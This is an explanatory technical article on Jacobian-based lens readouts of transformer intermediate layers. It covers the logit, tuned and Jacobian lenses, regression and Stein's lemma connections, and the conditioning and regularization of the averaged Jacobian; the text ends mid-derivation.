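# Regularizing Jacobian-based readouts of intermediate layers

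## What is a Jacobian-based readout of an intermediate layer?

A Jacobian-based readout is a technique for inspecting a language model partway through its computation. It multiplies the model's vector at an intermediate layer by a fixed matrix of averaged derivatives, then turns the result into a ranked list of words. The list describes what the vector tends to make the model say, either immediately or later in the text. Regularizing the readout means altering the matrix, for example by shrinking or deleting its weakest parts, so that noise and numerical instability affect the list less.

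The best-known version is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). It is designed to find concepts that a model uses but does not write down. It builds on two older methods, the logit lens and the tuned lens, and all three rely on the same feature of language model architecture.

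### The residual stream and the unembedding

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps one vector, the residual stream, usually with several thousand coordinates. Every layer reads this vector and adds an update to it. If $h_\ell$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is the layer's update, then

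$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell).$$

The update also depends on earlier tokens, because each layer contains an attention step that moves information between positions.

After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector, which means rescaling it to a standard size, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. This matrix has one row per vocabulary token, so the product contains one score per token. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. In the largest GPT-2 model, the residual stream has 1,600 coordinates and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens.

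The vector has the same length at every layer, so nothing stops a researcher from applying the unembedding early. A blogger writing as nostalgebraist did this with GPT-2 in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*, and found that the middle layers often yielded sensible guesses about the next word. This is the logit lens:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)).$$

This can work partly because each layer only adds to the vector. A layer can easily learn to leave the vector nearly unchanged, so the coordinates tend to keep their meaning from one layer to the next. But as nostalgebraist pointed out, a network could perform exactly the same computation as GPT-2 while rotating the vector arbitrarily between layers, and the unembedding would then produce nonsense.

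Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in two open models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens often returned the input token in more than half of the layers. They also noted that the final vector equals $h_\ell$ plus all the updates from later layers, and that the logit lens sets those updates to zero.

### The tuned lens

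Belrose and colleagues proposed to learn a correction. For each layer they fitted an affine map, that is, a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$, and applied the logit lens to the result:

$$\text{tuned lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)).$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the lens's probabilities and the model's actual output. This divergence is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they differ. Belrose and colleagues started each matrix at the identity and trained for 250 steps with a weight decay of 0.001. Weight decay pulls the learned numbers towards zero at each step, so even the original tuned lens was mildly regularized.

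### The Jacobian lens

The J-lens also inserts a matrix before the unembedding, but the matrix comes from measuring the model's sensitivity. A small nudge to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final vectors at positions $t' \ge t$. It cannot affect earlier positions, because tokens in these models do not attend to later tokens. For a small enough nudge, the shift at $t'$ is a linear function of the nudge, and the matrix of that function is the Jacobian $\partial h_{\text{final},t'} / \partial h_{\ell,t}$. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which coordinate $i$ of the final vector changes with coordinate $j$ of the intermediate vector.

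A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes two things: the general tendency of a direction to bring up a word, and whatever the model is doing with that word in that particular sentence. To isolate the general tendency, Gurnee and colleagues take an average:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{p,\;t,\;t' \ge t}\big[D_\ell^{(p)}(t, t')\big].$$

Here $D_\ell^{(p)}(t, t')$ stands for the Jacobian just described, for prompt $p$, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average. The average runs over the source position $t$, over all target positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards, and over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens each, drawn from text that resembles the model's pretraining data. The result is one square matrix per layer. To read an activation, one multiplies it by this matrix and then proceeds as the model itself would at the end:

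$$\text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)).$$

A sequence of 128 tokens contains 8,256 pairs of source and target positions, and computing a separate Jacobian for each would be slow. The published procedure instead runs the prompt through the model once and stores the residual stream at every layer. It then sums one coordinate of the final vector over all positions and uses backpropagation (the algorithm that computes derivatives when a network is trained) to find how the sum depends on every intermediate vector. Averaging those derivatives over the source positions gives one row of each layer's matrix. The procedure repeats this for every coordinate, then averages the matrices across prompts. A model with 4,096 coordinates therefore needs 4,096 backward passes per prompt, or about four million for the whole corpus, although in practice many of them run together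 in batches.

The formula averages over target positions. Summing instead makes the matrix $J_\ell$ too large by a constant factor, but the ranked list of words stays the same because the normalization step removes any positive overall scale. For the same reason, a regularization penalty that shrank every part of the matrix by the same proportion would have no effect on a J-lens readout, so a penalty can change the ranking only if it shrinks some parts more than others.

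The default lens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 departs from the formula by taking its derivatives at the second-to-last layer, because Gurnee and colleagues noticed that including the last layer sometimes added noisy tokens.

Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix turns the J-lens into the logit lens. *J-Lens*, a blog post that reports a failed replication on GPT-2, used this to check its code and found a difference of exactly zero between the two. Using the logit lens therefore amounts to assuming that the later layers, on average, pass a small change through unaltered.

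It is often useful to look at the lens one token at a time. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives the formula for the direction that belongs to a token $w$, its lens vector:

$$d_\ell(w) = J_\ell^{\top}\,\Gamma\,u_w,$$

where $u_w$ is the row of the unembedding for that token, written as a column, and $\Gamma$ is a diagonal matrix of learned weights in the final normalization. The score of $w$ is the inner product of $d_\ell(w)$ with the activation, divided by a scale factor that is the same for every token. Ranking the vocabulary therefore comes down to asking which lens vectors have the largest inner products with the activation.

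The tuned lens and the J-lens each supply one matrix per layer, but they derive it differently. The tuned lens is fitted to predict the output, so it can use any pattern in the activations that helps, whereas the J-lens measures only how the output responds to a small change in the activations. The two are mathematically related, and *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) works out when an averaged Jacobian approximates the best linear readout.

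### A readout from layer to layer

The difference is clearest on "two-hop" questions, which require the model to work out an intermediate fact that appears in neither the question nor the answer. A typical prompt, from the test set of the follow-up post *R-Lens*, is "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is". To answer "red", the model has to identify Mars.

Gurnee and colleagues published readouts for a two-hop prompt with the same intermediate and the same answer. They number layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth. Roughly the first third of the network gives mostly noise. After that, the top J-lens token is "color", then "Mars", then "red", the order one would expect the computation to follow. The logit lens also finds "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it returns fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gives "red" from layer 38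 onwards. "Mars" sometimes appears in its list, but ranks below the answer.

The pattern also appears outside Anthropic's models. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, applies both the logit lens and the J-lens to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens shows "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26, while the J-lens shows "spiders" at layer 21 and ranks it first from layer 22 to layer 24. This is a single prompt with a known answer, so it illustrates the method more than it tests it.

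Finding "spider" in a list does not prove that the model uses it. To check, Gurnee and colleagues edited the activations of Sonnet 4.5 on a similar prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. They measured how much of the activation lay along the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two amounts, and left everything else unchanged. The answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 two-hop prompts, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

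### Singular values, covariance and condition number

Regularization methods act on the internal structure of a matrix, and the singular value decomposition (SVD) is the standard way to describe that structure. It writes any matrix as a sum of simple terms:

$$J = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \cdots$$

The vectors $v_i$ are perpendicular directions in the input space, the $u_i$ are perpendicular directions in the output space, and the singular values $\sigma_i$ are nonnegative numbers in decreasing order. Each term takes the activation's component along $v_i$, multiplies it by $\sigma_i$, and outputs the result along $u_i$. If a singular value is close to zero, the corresponding input direction has little effect on the readout. Truncated SVD keeps the leading terms and discards the others.

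The covariance matrix describes the activations, not the layers that come after them. If $h$ is the activation at a layer and $\mu$ is its mean, the covariance is $C = \mathbb{E}[(h-\mu)(h-\mu)^{\top}]$, and for any unit vector $a$, $a^{\top} C a$ is the variance of the activations along $a$. In language models, this variance differs greatly between directions. Belrose and colleagues found that two outlier dimensions, which first appear at layer 4, dominate the covariance in the open model Pythia 12B. Real text barely moves the activations along some directions, called off-manifold directions. Such a direction may still have a large singular value in $J$, in which case the model would react strongly to a change that ordinary text almost never causes.

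The condition number of a matrix is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. A matrix that multiplies one coordinate by 10 and another by 0.01 has a condition number of 1,000. Applying this matrix causes no trouble, but inverting it magnifies errors in the second coordinate. Recovering that coordinate means dividing by 0.01, so an error of 0.01 in the output becomes an error of 1 in the estimate. The same error in the first coordinate becomes 0.001. The singular values of a covariance matrix are variances, so a few outlier dimensions and many that barely vary are enough to make its condition number very large.

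### What makes a readout good?

Researchers have judged lenses on prediction, recovery and control. For prediction, the lens's probabilities should match the model's output. For recovery, a concept the model is known to need, such as Mars, should appear near the top of the lens's list. For control, removing or swapping a lens vector should change the model's behavior in the way its word implies.

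These standards can conflict. When Gurnee and colleagues compared three lenses, the tuned lens was the best at prediction and the J-lens the worst, but the J-lens did best on recovery and control. This can happen because a lens that outputs "red" at layer 38 predicts well precisely by skipping "Mars". In the failed replication on GPT-2, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers, but the test was whether each lens recovered the model's own next token. The result is therefore evidence against the J-lens as a predictor, but it doesn't test whether the J-lens recovers intermediates.

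A readout can also recover information that the model isn't using for the task at hand. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution that the tokens a logit lens decodes show at most what information one could extract from an activation, not what the model does with it. An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows that the same caution applies to the J-lens. They gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages without naming the language. "Spanish" appeared in the readout both when the model had to name a famous author in that language and when it had to continue the passage. Swapping the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the continuation stayed in fluent Spanish. The readout correctly identified the language in both tasks, but the model depended on the "Spanish" direction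 only when naming the author.

A successful edit doesn't prove what a direction represents. If the lens vector for "spider" contained some of the vector for "8", swapping it could change the answer without involving the concept of a spider. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by comparing swaps of intermediate concepts, such as "spider", with swaps of answers, such as "8". The intermediate swaps took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network, which is hard to explain if they worked only through a component of the answer's vector.

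Because of this conflict, no regularization penalty is simply "correct". Choosing a penalty's strength requires a score to optimize, and if that score is agreement with the model's output, the choice can favor a lens that skips the intermediates. Off-manifold directions pose a related problem, which follows from the algebra rather than from any experiment. If a penalty on a fitted lens suppresses directions in which activations hardly vary, prediction on ordinary text barely suffers, because those directions contribute almost nothing there. But an edit can push the activation along such a direction, and the penalized lens would then predict no change even though the model's output might change a lot.

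## Where does an inverse problem arise?

Mathematicians developed regularization for inverse problems, in which one tries to recover a cause from its observed result. To judge whether a lens needs regularizing, it therefore helps to know whether building or using it requires solving such a problem. At first, neither building nor using the J-lens appears to require this.

### Well-posed and ill-posed problems

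*Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems* (Bednarski and Roith, 2025) defines an inverse problem as recovering an unknown $u$ from data $f = Au$, where the operator $A$ describes how $u$ produces the data. Real measurements contain noise $\varepsilon$, so in practice one has only $Au + \varepsilon$. In a CT scan, for example, $u$ is the image of the body's interior, and $f$ records how much each X-ray weakened while passing through the body.

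In 1902 Jacques Hadamard proposed three conditions for a well-posed problem:

1. A solution exists for any data.
2. There is only one solution.
3. The solution changes continuously with the data.

A problem that fails any of these is ill-posed. The third condition usually causes the most trouble, and differentiation is the standard example. If $f$ is a measured curve and $u$ is its slope, the forward process $A$ is integration. Adding a ripple $\delta \sin(2\pi k x)$ to the curve changes its height by at most $\delta$, but changes its slope by up to $2\pi k \delta$. With $\delta = 0.001$ and $k = 1{,}000$, the ripple would be invisible on a graph, yet it changes the estimated slope by up to 6.3.

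A lens is a finite matrix, and every linear map between finite-dimensional spaces is continuous, so *Regularization of Inverse Problems* (2020) treats the finite case as solved in principle by least squares. In practice, the inversion is still unstable when the matrix has a large condition number. *The regularized tau estimator* (2016) counts this as a violation of Hadamard's third condition, because the estimates become too sensitive to small deviations in the measurements.

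### What the J-lens does not invert

None of this seems to apply to the J-lens. Its matrix is an average of derivatives, and an average always exists, is unique and changes continuously with the values being averaged. The readout only applies this matrix, so it never divides by a small singular value.

Even the differentiation is harmless. The ripple is a problem when the derivative has to be estimated from a measured curve, but backpropagation applies the chain rule to the network's own formulas, so the derivative is exact apart from rounding.

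The objection is correct about the recipe. But a matrix of this kind can also be fitted to recorded activations, and fitting it requires an inversion. Under certain assumptions, both methods give the same matrix.

### The least-squares slope

Suppose that a researcher has no derivatives, only recorded pairs of an activation $h$ and a vector $y$ that the lens should predict. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, $y$ is the average of the final vectors at the current and later positions, to match the average in the J-lens. The best affine map minimizes

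$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - (Wh + b)\rVert^2.$$

Setting the derivatives with respect to $W$ and $b$ to zero gives the condition $W C = \text{Cov}(y,h)$, where $C$ is the activation covariance and $\text{Cov}(y,h) = \mathbb{E}[(y - \mathbb{E}y)(h-\mu)^{\top}]$ records how outputs and activations vary together. The solution is

$$W^* = \text{Cov}(y,h)\,C^{-1}, \qquad b^* = \mathbb{E}[y] - W^*\mu.$$

This is an inverse problem in Bednarski and Roith's sense. The unknown is $W$, the data are $\text{Cov}(y,h)$, and the forward process is multiplication by $C$. The parallel holds for regression in general, as De Vito, Rosasco and colleagues (2005) discuss in *Learning from Examples as an Inverse Problem*.

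If the activations never vary along some direction, $C$ has no inverse, and changing how $W$ acts on that direction does not change the lens's predictions. The solution is then not unique, which violates Hadamard's second condition. If the activations vary only slightly along that direction, the solution is unique but unstable, because the formula divides any error in $\text{Cov}(y,h)$ by that small variance.

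Such an error may not show up in the lens's predictions. If the estimate of $W$ is wrong by $\Delta$, this adds an average squared error of $\text{tr}(\Delta C \Delta^{\top})$ to the predictions, which weights the error in each direction by the variance in that direction. A fitted lens can therefore make stable predictions even when its matrix is unstable. *Regularization of Inverse Problems* describes the same dependence on how error is measured for differentiation, which becomes well-posed if the measured size of the noise includes the size of its slope.

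### Why the average derivative can equal the slope

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* shows that the average Jacobian equals $W^*$ when the activations are Gaussian. The proof uses Stein's lemma, and its main step is integration by parts.

Let $y = f(h)$, and let $p(h)$ be the probability density of the activations, which the proof assumes to be smooth and positive everywhere. The average derivative of output coordinate $i$ with respect to input coordinate $j$ is

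$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial h_j}\right] = \int \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial h_j}\,p(h)\,dh.$$

Integration by parts moves the derivative from $f_i$ to $p$ and changes the sign. It also leaves a boundary term, which vanishes if $f_i(h)\,p(h)$ goes to zero far from the origin:

$$\int \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial h_j}\,p(h)\,dh = -\int f_i(h)\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial h_j}\,dh.$$

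The derivative of $p$ equals $p$ times the derivative of $\log p$, so the right-hand side is again an average over activations. Write $s(h) = \nabla \log p(h)$, which statisticians call the score function (it has nothing to do with token scores). Collecting all the coordinates into a matrix gives

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = -\mathbb{E}[f(h)\,s(h)^{\top}].$$

So far nothing depends on the shape of the distribution. For a Gaussian, $\log p(h)$ is a constant minus $\tfrac{1}{2}(h-\mu)^{\top}C^{-1}(h-\mu)$, and its gradient is $s(h) = -C^{-1}(h-\mu)$. Substituting this yields

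$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathbb{E}[f(h)(h-\mu)^{\top}]\,C^{-1} = \text{Cov}(f(h),h)\,C^{-1} = W^*.$$

If these assumptions held, the J-lens would solve the regression problem indirectly. Regression has to invert $C$ to get its matrix, but the J-lens would get the same matrix by averaging, without dividing by small variances. That would be an advantage in layers where the activations vary little along many directions.

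### When the activations are not Gaussian

For any other distribution, the score function has an extra part, $s(h) = -C^{-1}(h-\mu) + r(h)$, and $r$ is zero only in the Gaussian case. Substituting this into the general identity gives the exact gap in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*:

$$W^* - \mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(h) - \mathbb{E}f(h))\,r(h)^{\top}\big].$$

The paper bounds the gap by the root-mean-square variation of the output multiplied by that of $r$. One more step of algebra gives a more informative version. Applying the general identity to the function $h - \mu$ shows that $\mathbb{E}[(h-\mu)\,r(h)^{\top}] = 0$, so the linear part of $f$ contributes nothing. If $e(h)$ is the part of the output that the best affine map misses, then

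$$W^* - \mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathbb{E}[e(h)\,r(h)^{\top}].$$

The gap therefore requires both a curved function and a non-Gaussian distribution. If either is missing, the two matrices agree.

For example, suppose $f(x) = x^3$, where $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1. The derivative, $3x^2$, averages 3 for every such distribution. The regression slope is $\text{Cov}(x^3, x)/\text{Var}(x) = \mathbb{E}[x^4]$, which depends strongly on the distribution.

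| Distribution of $x$ | Average derivative | Regression slope |
|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 3 | 3 |
| Laplace (heavier tails) | 3 | 6 |
| +1 or −1, equally likely | 3 | 1 |

In the last row, $g(x) = x$ produces the same outputs as $x^3$, since both return +1 at +1 and −1 at −1, but its derivative is 1 instead of 3. The recorded inputs and outputs therefore do not determine the derivative, and Hadamard's second condition fails. The J-lens avoids this problem by differentiating the network itself. It would correctly give 3, but that value describes what happens when $x$ moves slightly away from +1 or −1, which never occurs in the data.

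Whether the derivative or the regression slope is more useful depends on the size of the edit. Raising $x$ from 1 to 1.01 increases $x^3$ by 0.0303, close to the 0.03 that the derivative predicts. Switching $x$ from +1 to −1 changes $x^3$ by −2, as the regression slope predicts, while the derivative predicts −6. Swapping "spider" for "ant" is a large change, so the definition of a derivative does not guarantee that the swap will work. Gurnee and colleagues found by experiment that such swaps often do.

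A J-lens ranking ignores overall scale, so the difference between 3 and 1 would not affect it if there were only one coordinate. With thousands of coordinates, the mismatch can vary across directions, which can change the ranking.

The two-point case is relevant to real models because a model with a finite vocabulary and sequences of limited length can produce only finitely many activation vectors. Strictly speaking, its activations therefore have no smooth density. Most layers have so many possible vectors that a smooth density may still be a good approximation. The approximation is probably worst in the earliest layers, where the vector contains little beyond the identity of the current token and the activations should form separate clusters.

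### How far apart are they in real models?

In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object to the regression interpretation because transformer activations are far from Gaussian. Some coordinates have heavy tails, and a few activations are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The Laplace row of the table shows why this matters. Rare large values raise $\mathbb{E}[x^4]$ much more than $\mathbb{E}[x^2]$, so the regression slope can depend heavily on a few outliers.

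They also point out that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians in the average. For example, if the Jacobian is a rotation by 90 degrees in one context and by −90 degrees in another, each rotation preserves the length of every vector, but their average is the zero matrix. Ostrow and colleagues argue that the J-lens is better understood as a filter. It favors directions along which a small change grows from layer to layer and has a similar effect across token positions and contexts. This account does not depend on the variance of the activations, so a direction that the lens favors may carry almost none of the variance or almost all of it.

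A direct test of the equality supports the objection about tails. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 (12 layers, 768 coordinates) and compared two descriptions of the update that a layer adds to the residual stream. One was the least-squares map from the incoming activation to the update, and the other was the average Jacobian of the update. On real activations, their cosine similarity was 0.44, where 1 means the two matrices are proportional and 0 means they are unrelated. On synthetic Gaussian activations with the same mean and covariance, it rose to 0.98.

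The layers were the same in both cases, so the shape of the distribution must account for most of the gap. The gap was also more in direction than in size. Oskin isolated the antisymmetric part of the least-squares map, which rotates activations instead of stretching them. Replacing real activations with Gaussian ones turned this part by about 65 degrees but shrank it by less than a fifth. The change in direction is what matters for a readout that ignores overall scale.

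It is unclear how much of this carries over to the J-lens. Oskin compared only the updates, but the full map from one layer to the next also includes the identity, because each layer adds its update to the existing vector. Including that shared part would probably make the two maps look more alike. However, the J-lens spans all the remaining layers instead of one, and *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* reports that the gap is wider for layers further from the output.

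### The output depends on other positions

Even perfectly Gaussian activations would not rescue the equality, because the proof treats the output as a function of a single activation. In a transformer, the final vector at position $t'$ also depends on the activations at other positions. Call these $c$, and suppose that the rest of the network is linear:

$$y = Ah + Bc.$$

The derivative with respect to $h$, with $c$ held fixed, is $A$. The regression slope is

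$$W^* = A + B\,\text{Cov}(c,h)\,C^{-1}.$$

Statisticians call the second term omitted-variable bias. For example, let $y = h + 2c$, where $h$ and $c$ are scalars, $h$ has variance 1 and the covariance of $c$ and $h$ is 0.5. The derivative of $y$ with respect to $h$ is 1, but the slope from regressing $y$ on $h$ alone is 2. They differ even though $y$ is linear in $h$ and $c$, and both variables can be Gaussian.

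In a language model, activations at other positions will be correlated with $h$ because attention copies information between positions. In "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is", the activation at "is" may contain a trace of the word "color". Later layers might not use that trace and instead read "color" directly from the earlier position. A regression lens would still give weight to the trace because the trace predicts the output, while the J-lens would not, because changing the trace would not change the output. Gurnee and colleagues call the tuned lens's objective correlational rather than causal, and the extra term is one precise form of that difference.

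The regression slope is therefore a poor standard of correctness for the J-lens. A penalty that brings the lens closer to $W^*$ may be reducing noise, or it may be adding the correlations that the J-lens leaves out. The derivation is still useful because it shows that the covariance has to be inverted only when one works from recorded activations instead of derivatives.

### Where lenses do invert

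The inverse problem is plainest in regression lenses, since fitting one by least squares means computing $C^{-1}$ or solving an equivalent system of equations. The tuned lens minimizes KL divergence by gradient descent, so it never forms the inverse, but it has the same difficulty. Its loss barely changes with the part of the matrix that acts on low-variance directions, so training moves that part slowly, and the result depends on the starting point and the number of steps. Gurnee and colleagues found that in roughly the first third of the network the tuned lens's matrix was effectively the identity, and its advantage over the logit lens there came from the constant vector alone. Belrose and colleagues initialize the matrices to the identity, so slow training is one possible explanation, but the best linear correction in those layers may also be small.

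The template lens, which Gurnee and colleagues built for words that span several tokens, inverts a covariance openly. They took about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages that each stop just before a given word would naturally appear. For each word $w$, they averaged the activations at the end of its passages to get a mean vector $\mu_w$. The direction for the word is

$$t_w = (C + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu),$$

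where $\mu$ and $C$ are the mean and covariance over the passages and $\lambda$ is a small ridge term. Adding $\lambda$ to every variance stops the inverse from blowing up in directions where the activations hardly move.

Stein's lemma connects this formula to the J-lens. Let $g(h)$ be the probability that the next word is $w$. The average of $g(h)(h-\mu)$ equals the overall frequency of $w$ times $\mu_w - \mu$. If activations are Gaussian, the lemma implies that the average gradient of $g$ is proportional to $C^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$, which is the template without its ridge term. Gurnee and colleagues offer this as motivation rather than proof, and they name the same two weaknesses, that activations are not Gaussian and that the probability depends on more than one activation. Like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes skips to the answer, as expected of a method that measures correlation.

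There is also an open template lens for Qwen3.6-27B in the Hugging Face collection *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*. It covers 13,174 words and phrases, including "ice cream" and "New Zealand", and scores each one by the cosine between the activation and its template. The cosine doesn't depend on the template's length, so a ridge term can change these readouts only by changing the templates' directions.

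The J-lens itself involves an inversion once researchers use it to edit activations. Before swapping two concepts, Gurnee and colleagues put their lens vectors side by side in a matrix $V = [v_s\; v_t]$ and compute the activation's coordinates

$$z = V^{\dagger}h = (V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}h.$$

The two-by-two matrix $V^{\top}V$ is close to singular when the two lens vectors are nearly parallel, which may happen when they represent related words.

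Sparse decomposition is a harder inversion, which expresses an activation as a sum of lens vectors to list the active concepts instead of ranking the whole vocabulary. Because there are more lens vectors than coordinates, an activation has infinitely many such decompositions, so Hadamard's second condition fails. Gurnee and colleagues restrict the sum to a small number of vectors, usually no more than 25, with nonnegative coefficients. This restriction is a form of regularization, since *The regularized tau estimator* defines regularizing as adding prior information about the solution and lists sparsity as one common choice.

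Under this restriction, an exact solution generally doesn't exist. In their experiments, the sparse sum never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance of the activations. Finding the best small set of vectors is also computationally intractable in general, so they use an approximate search called gradient pursuit. The concepts it selects can differ from those at the top of the ordinary J-lens list, because a word that ranks high by inner product may receive a coefficient of zero if a near-synonym already accounts for the same part of the activation.

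## When is the map from a layer to the output ill-conditioned?

The answer depends on which matrix we mean. A regression lens inverts the activation covariance, which is ill-conditioned when activations vary much more along some directions than others. The J-lens relies on the averaged Jacobian, which is ill-conditioned when the later layers respond much more strongly to some directions than others. These two matrices can have very different spectra (lists of singular values).

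### How unevenly activations vary

Outlier dimensions, such as those in Pythia 12B, and rare, extremely large activations can both make the covariance ill-conditioned. Many of these large activations occur at the first few positions of a text, which act as "attention sinks", meaning that attention heads attend to them almost regardless of what the text is about. Ostrow and colleagues leave out the first 16 positions for this reason when they fit a J-lens. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) leaves out the same number.

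Suppose that every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1, except that one of them takes the value 100 at a single position in each sequence of 128. The variance of that coordinate is then about 78. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, this one position per sequence raises the condition number of the covariance from 1 to about 78.

In *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) roughly measured how few directions matter locally. For each activation, they found its 128 nearest neighbors in a corpus and kept the directions that accounted for 99 percent of the neighbors' spread. In OLMo-2 7B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, these directions numbered at most 128 but contained about 98 percent of the activation's squared length. The share was much lower in Qwen-2.5 7B and Llama-3.2 3B, and Mackey and colleagues doubt that the OLMo-2 result reflects the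 true local shape of the activations.

### How unevenly the later layers respond

A Jacobian can be ill-conditioned because its layer is far from the output. Ostrow and colleagues describe each singular value $\sigma_i$ of a Jacobian spanning $T$ layers by its average growth rate per layer, $\chi_i = \frac{1}{T}\log \sigma_i$, known as a finite-time Lyapunov exponent. The condition number is then $e^{T(\chi_{\max} - \chi_{\min})}$. If the fastest and slowest rates differ by 0.1, the condition number is about 7 across 20 layers and 55 across 40.

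Gurnee and colleagues found that the variance of the J-lens vectors is spread least evenly across dimensions in layers far from the output. For each layer of Sonnet 4.5, they measured the fraction of the residual stream's dimensions needed to capture a given share of the variance across all the lens vectors. This fraction is small in the early layers, rises sharply around layer 38, where readable content appears, and rises again near the output as the averaged Jacobian approaches the identity. The early lens vectors occupy so few dimensions that they are nearly orthogonal to the logit lens's vectors for the same tokens. Over the next 20 or so layers, the cosine similarity between the two sets rises to about 0.7.

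Low rank here means low effective rank. Gurnee and colleagues note that the lens vectors typically span the whole residual stream, so no singular value is exactly zero and the strict rank is full. But a singular value of 0.000001 adds as much to the strict rank as a singular value of 1.

The Jacobian for a single prompt can be even more uneven. In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden computes a matrix that maps an input token's embedding to the model's output vector, with the attention weights, gates and normalization factors frozen at their values for that prompt. The matrix's stable rank is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Over 100 short phrases, the stable rank for the first token averaged 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. At 1.01, one direction accounts for about 99 percent of the sum, and a matrix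 with 2,560 singular values, as in Qwen 3 4B, must have a condition number of at least about 500. These figures do not transfer directly to the J-lens, because Golden's matrices start at the input and freeze part of the network.

Averaging can make the spectrum flatter or steeper. Ostrow and colleagues give an example in which every matrix has the same rapidly decaying singular values, but randomly assigned to different directions, so the average has a flat spectrum. In two dimensions, the matrices $\text{diag}(1, 0.01)$ and $\text{diag}(0.01, 1)$ each have a condition number of 100, but their average has a condition number of 1. Conversely, $\text{diag}(1, 1)$ and $\text{diag}(1, -0.98)$ are both well-conditioned, but their average, $\text{diag}(1, 0.01)$, has a condition number of 100 because the responses along the second direction nearly cancel.

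Ostrow and colleagues computed 768 Jacobians in each of four open models (Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B), using texts that included Wikipedia articles in six languages, code, poems, recipes and contracts. In all four models, the spectrum of the average Jacobian differed visibly from the spectra of the individual Jacobians. The researchers also fitted power laws to the spectra, in which the $k$-th singular value is proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$. A power law has no sudden drop that would mark a natural place to truncate the matrix.

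These Jacobians run from the middle of each model to its last block and measure only the effect on the next token position. The J-lens also includes the effect on the same position, where the residual stream carries the activation forward unchanged. This adds the identity matrix, which scales all directions equally, so the spectrum of the full J-lens is probably flatter.

Wang and Reid measured how much cancels over longer distances. They divided the norm of the averaged Jacobian by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. For the Frobenius norm, this ratio is the root-mean-square singular value, which equals 1 for the identity. In Ouro-2.6B, a model that runs the same 48 layers four times, the ratio was 1.24 one block from the target and between 0.13 and 0.3 beyond one full pass through the layers. In Qwen3.6-27B, it was 0.46 at a distance of 39 layers, and the lens's top token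 matched the model's final prediction only 2 percent of the time.

The same lens still ranked "Italy" first on a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot". Wang and Reid conclude that averaging cancels most of the matrix but preserves a few directions whose effects are consistent across prompts. A small overall norm is therefore weak evidence that a lens is unusable, especially since the final normalization removes the overall scale.

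It is unclear whether the low effective rank in early layers is a fault of the lens. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the lens may fail to resolve content that is present, or that early layers may hold no content of the kind it is meant to detect. In an experiment whose main measurement did not use the lens, they replaced a country's input embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and tracked the activations. The activations changed smoothly with the mixture in early layers, but from about layer 38 they switched abruptly from one country to the other. This shows that something in the model changes at that depth, but it does not show that earlier layers lack readable content. If the content is present but its effects cancel in the average, penalizing the matrix cannot recover it.

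### Applying the matrix and inverting it

The singular value decomposition shows what a steep spectrum does to a readout:

$$J h = \sum_i \sigma_i \langle v_i, h\rangle u_i.$$

If one singular value is 1 and another is 0.01, content along the weaker direction has to be 100 times larger to have an equally large effect on the final vector. Weak directions effectively vanish from the readout, and the final normalization does not restore them because it rescales all the terms together.

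Finding the activation that would produce a given final vector $y$ means dividing by the singular values instead:

$$h = \sum_i \frac{\langle u_i, y\rangle}{\sigma_i} v_i.$$

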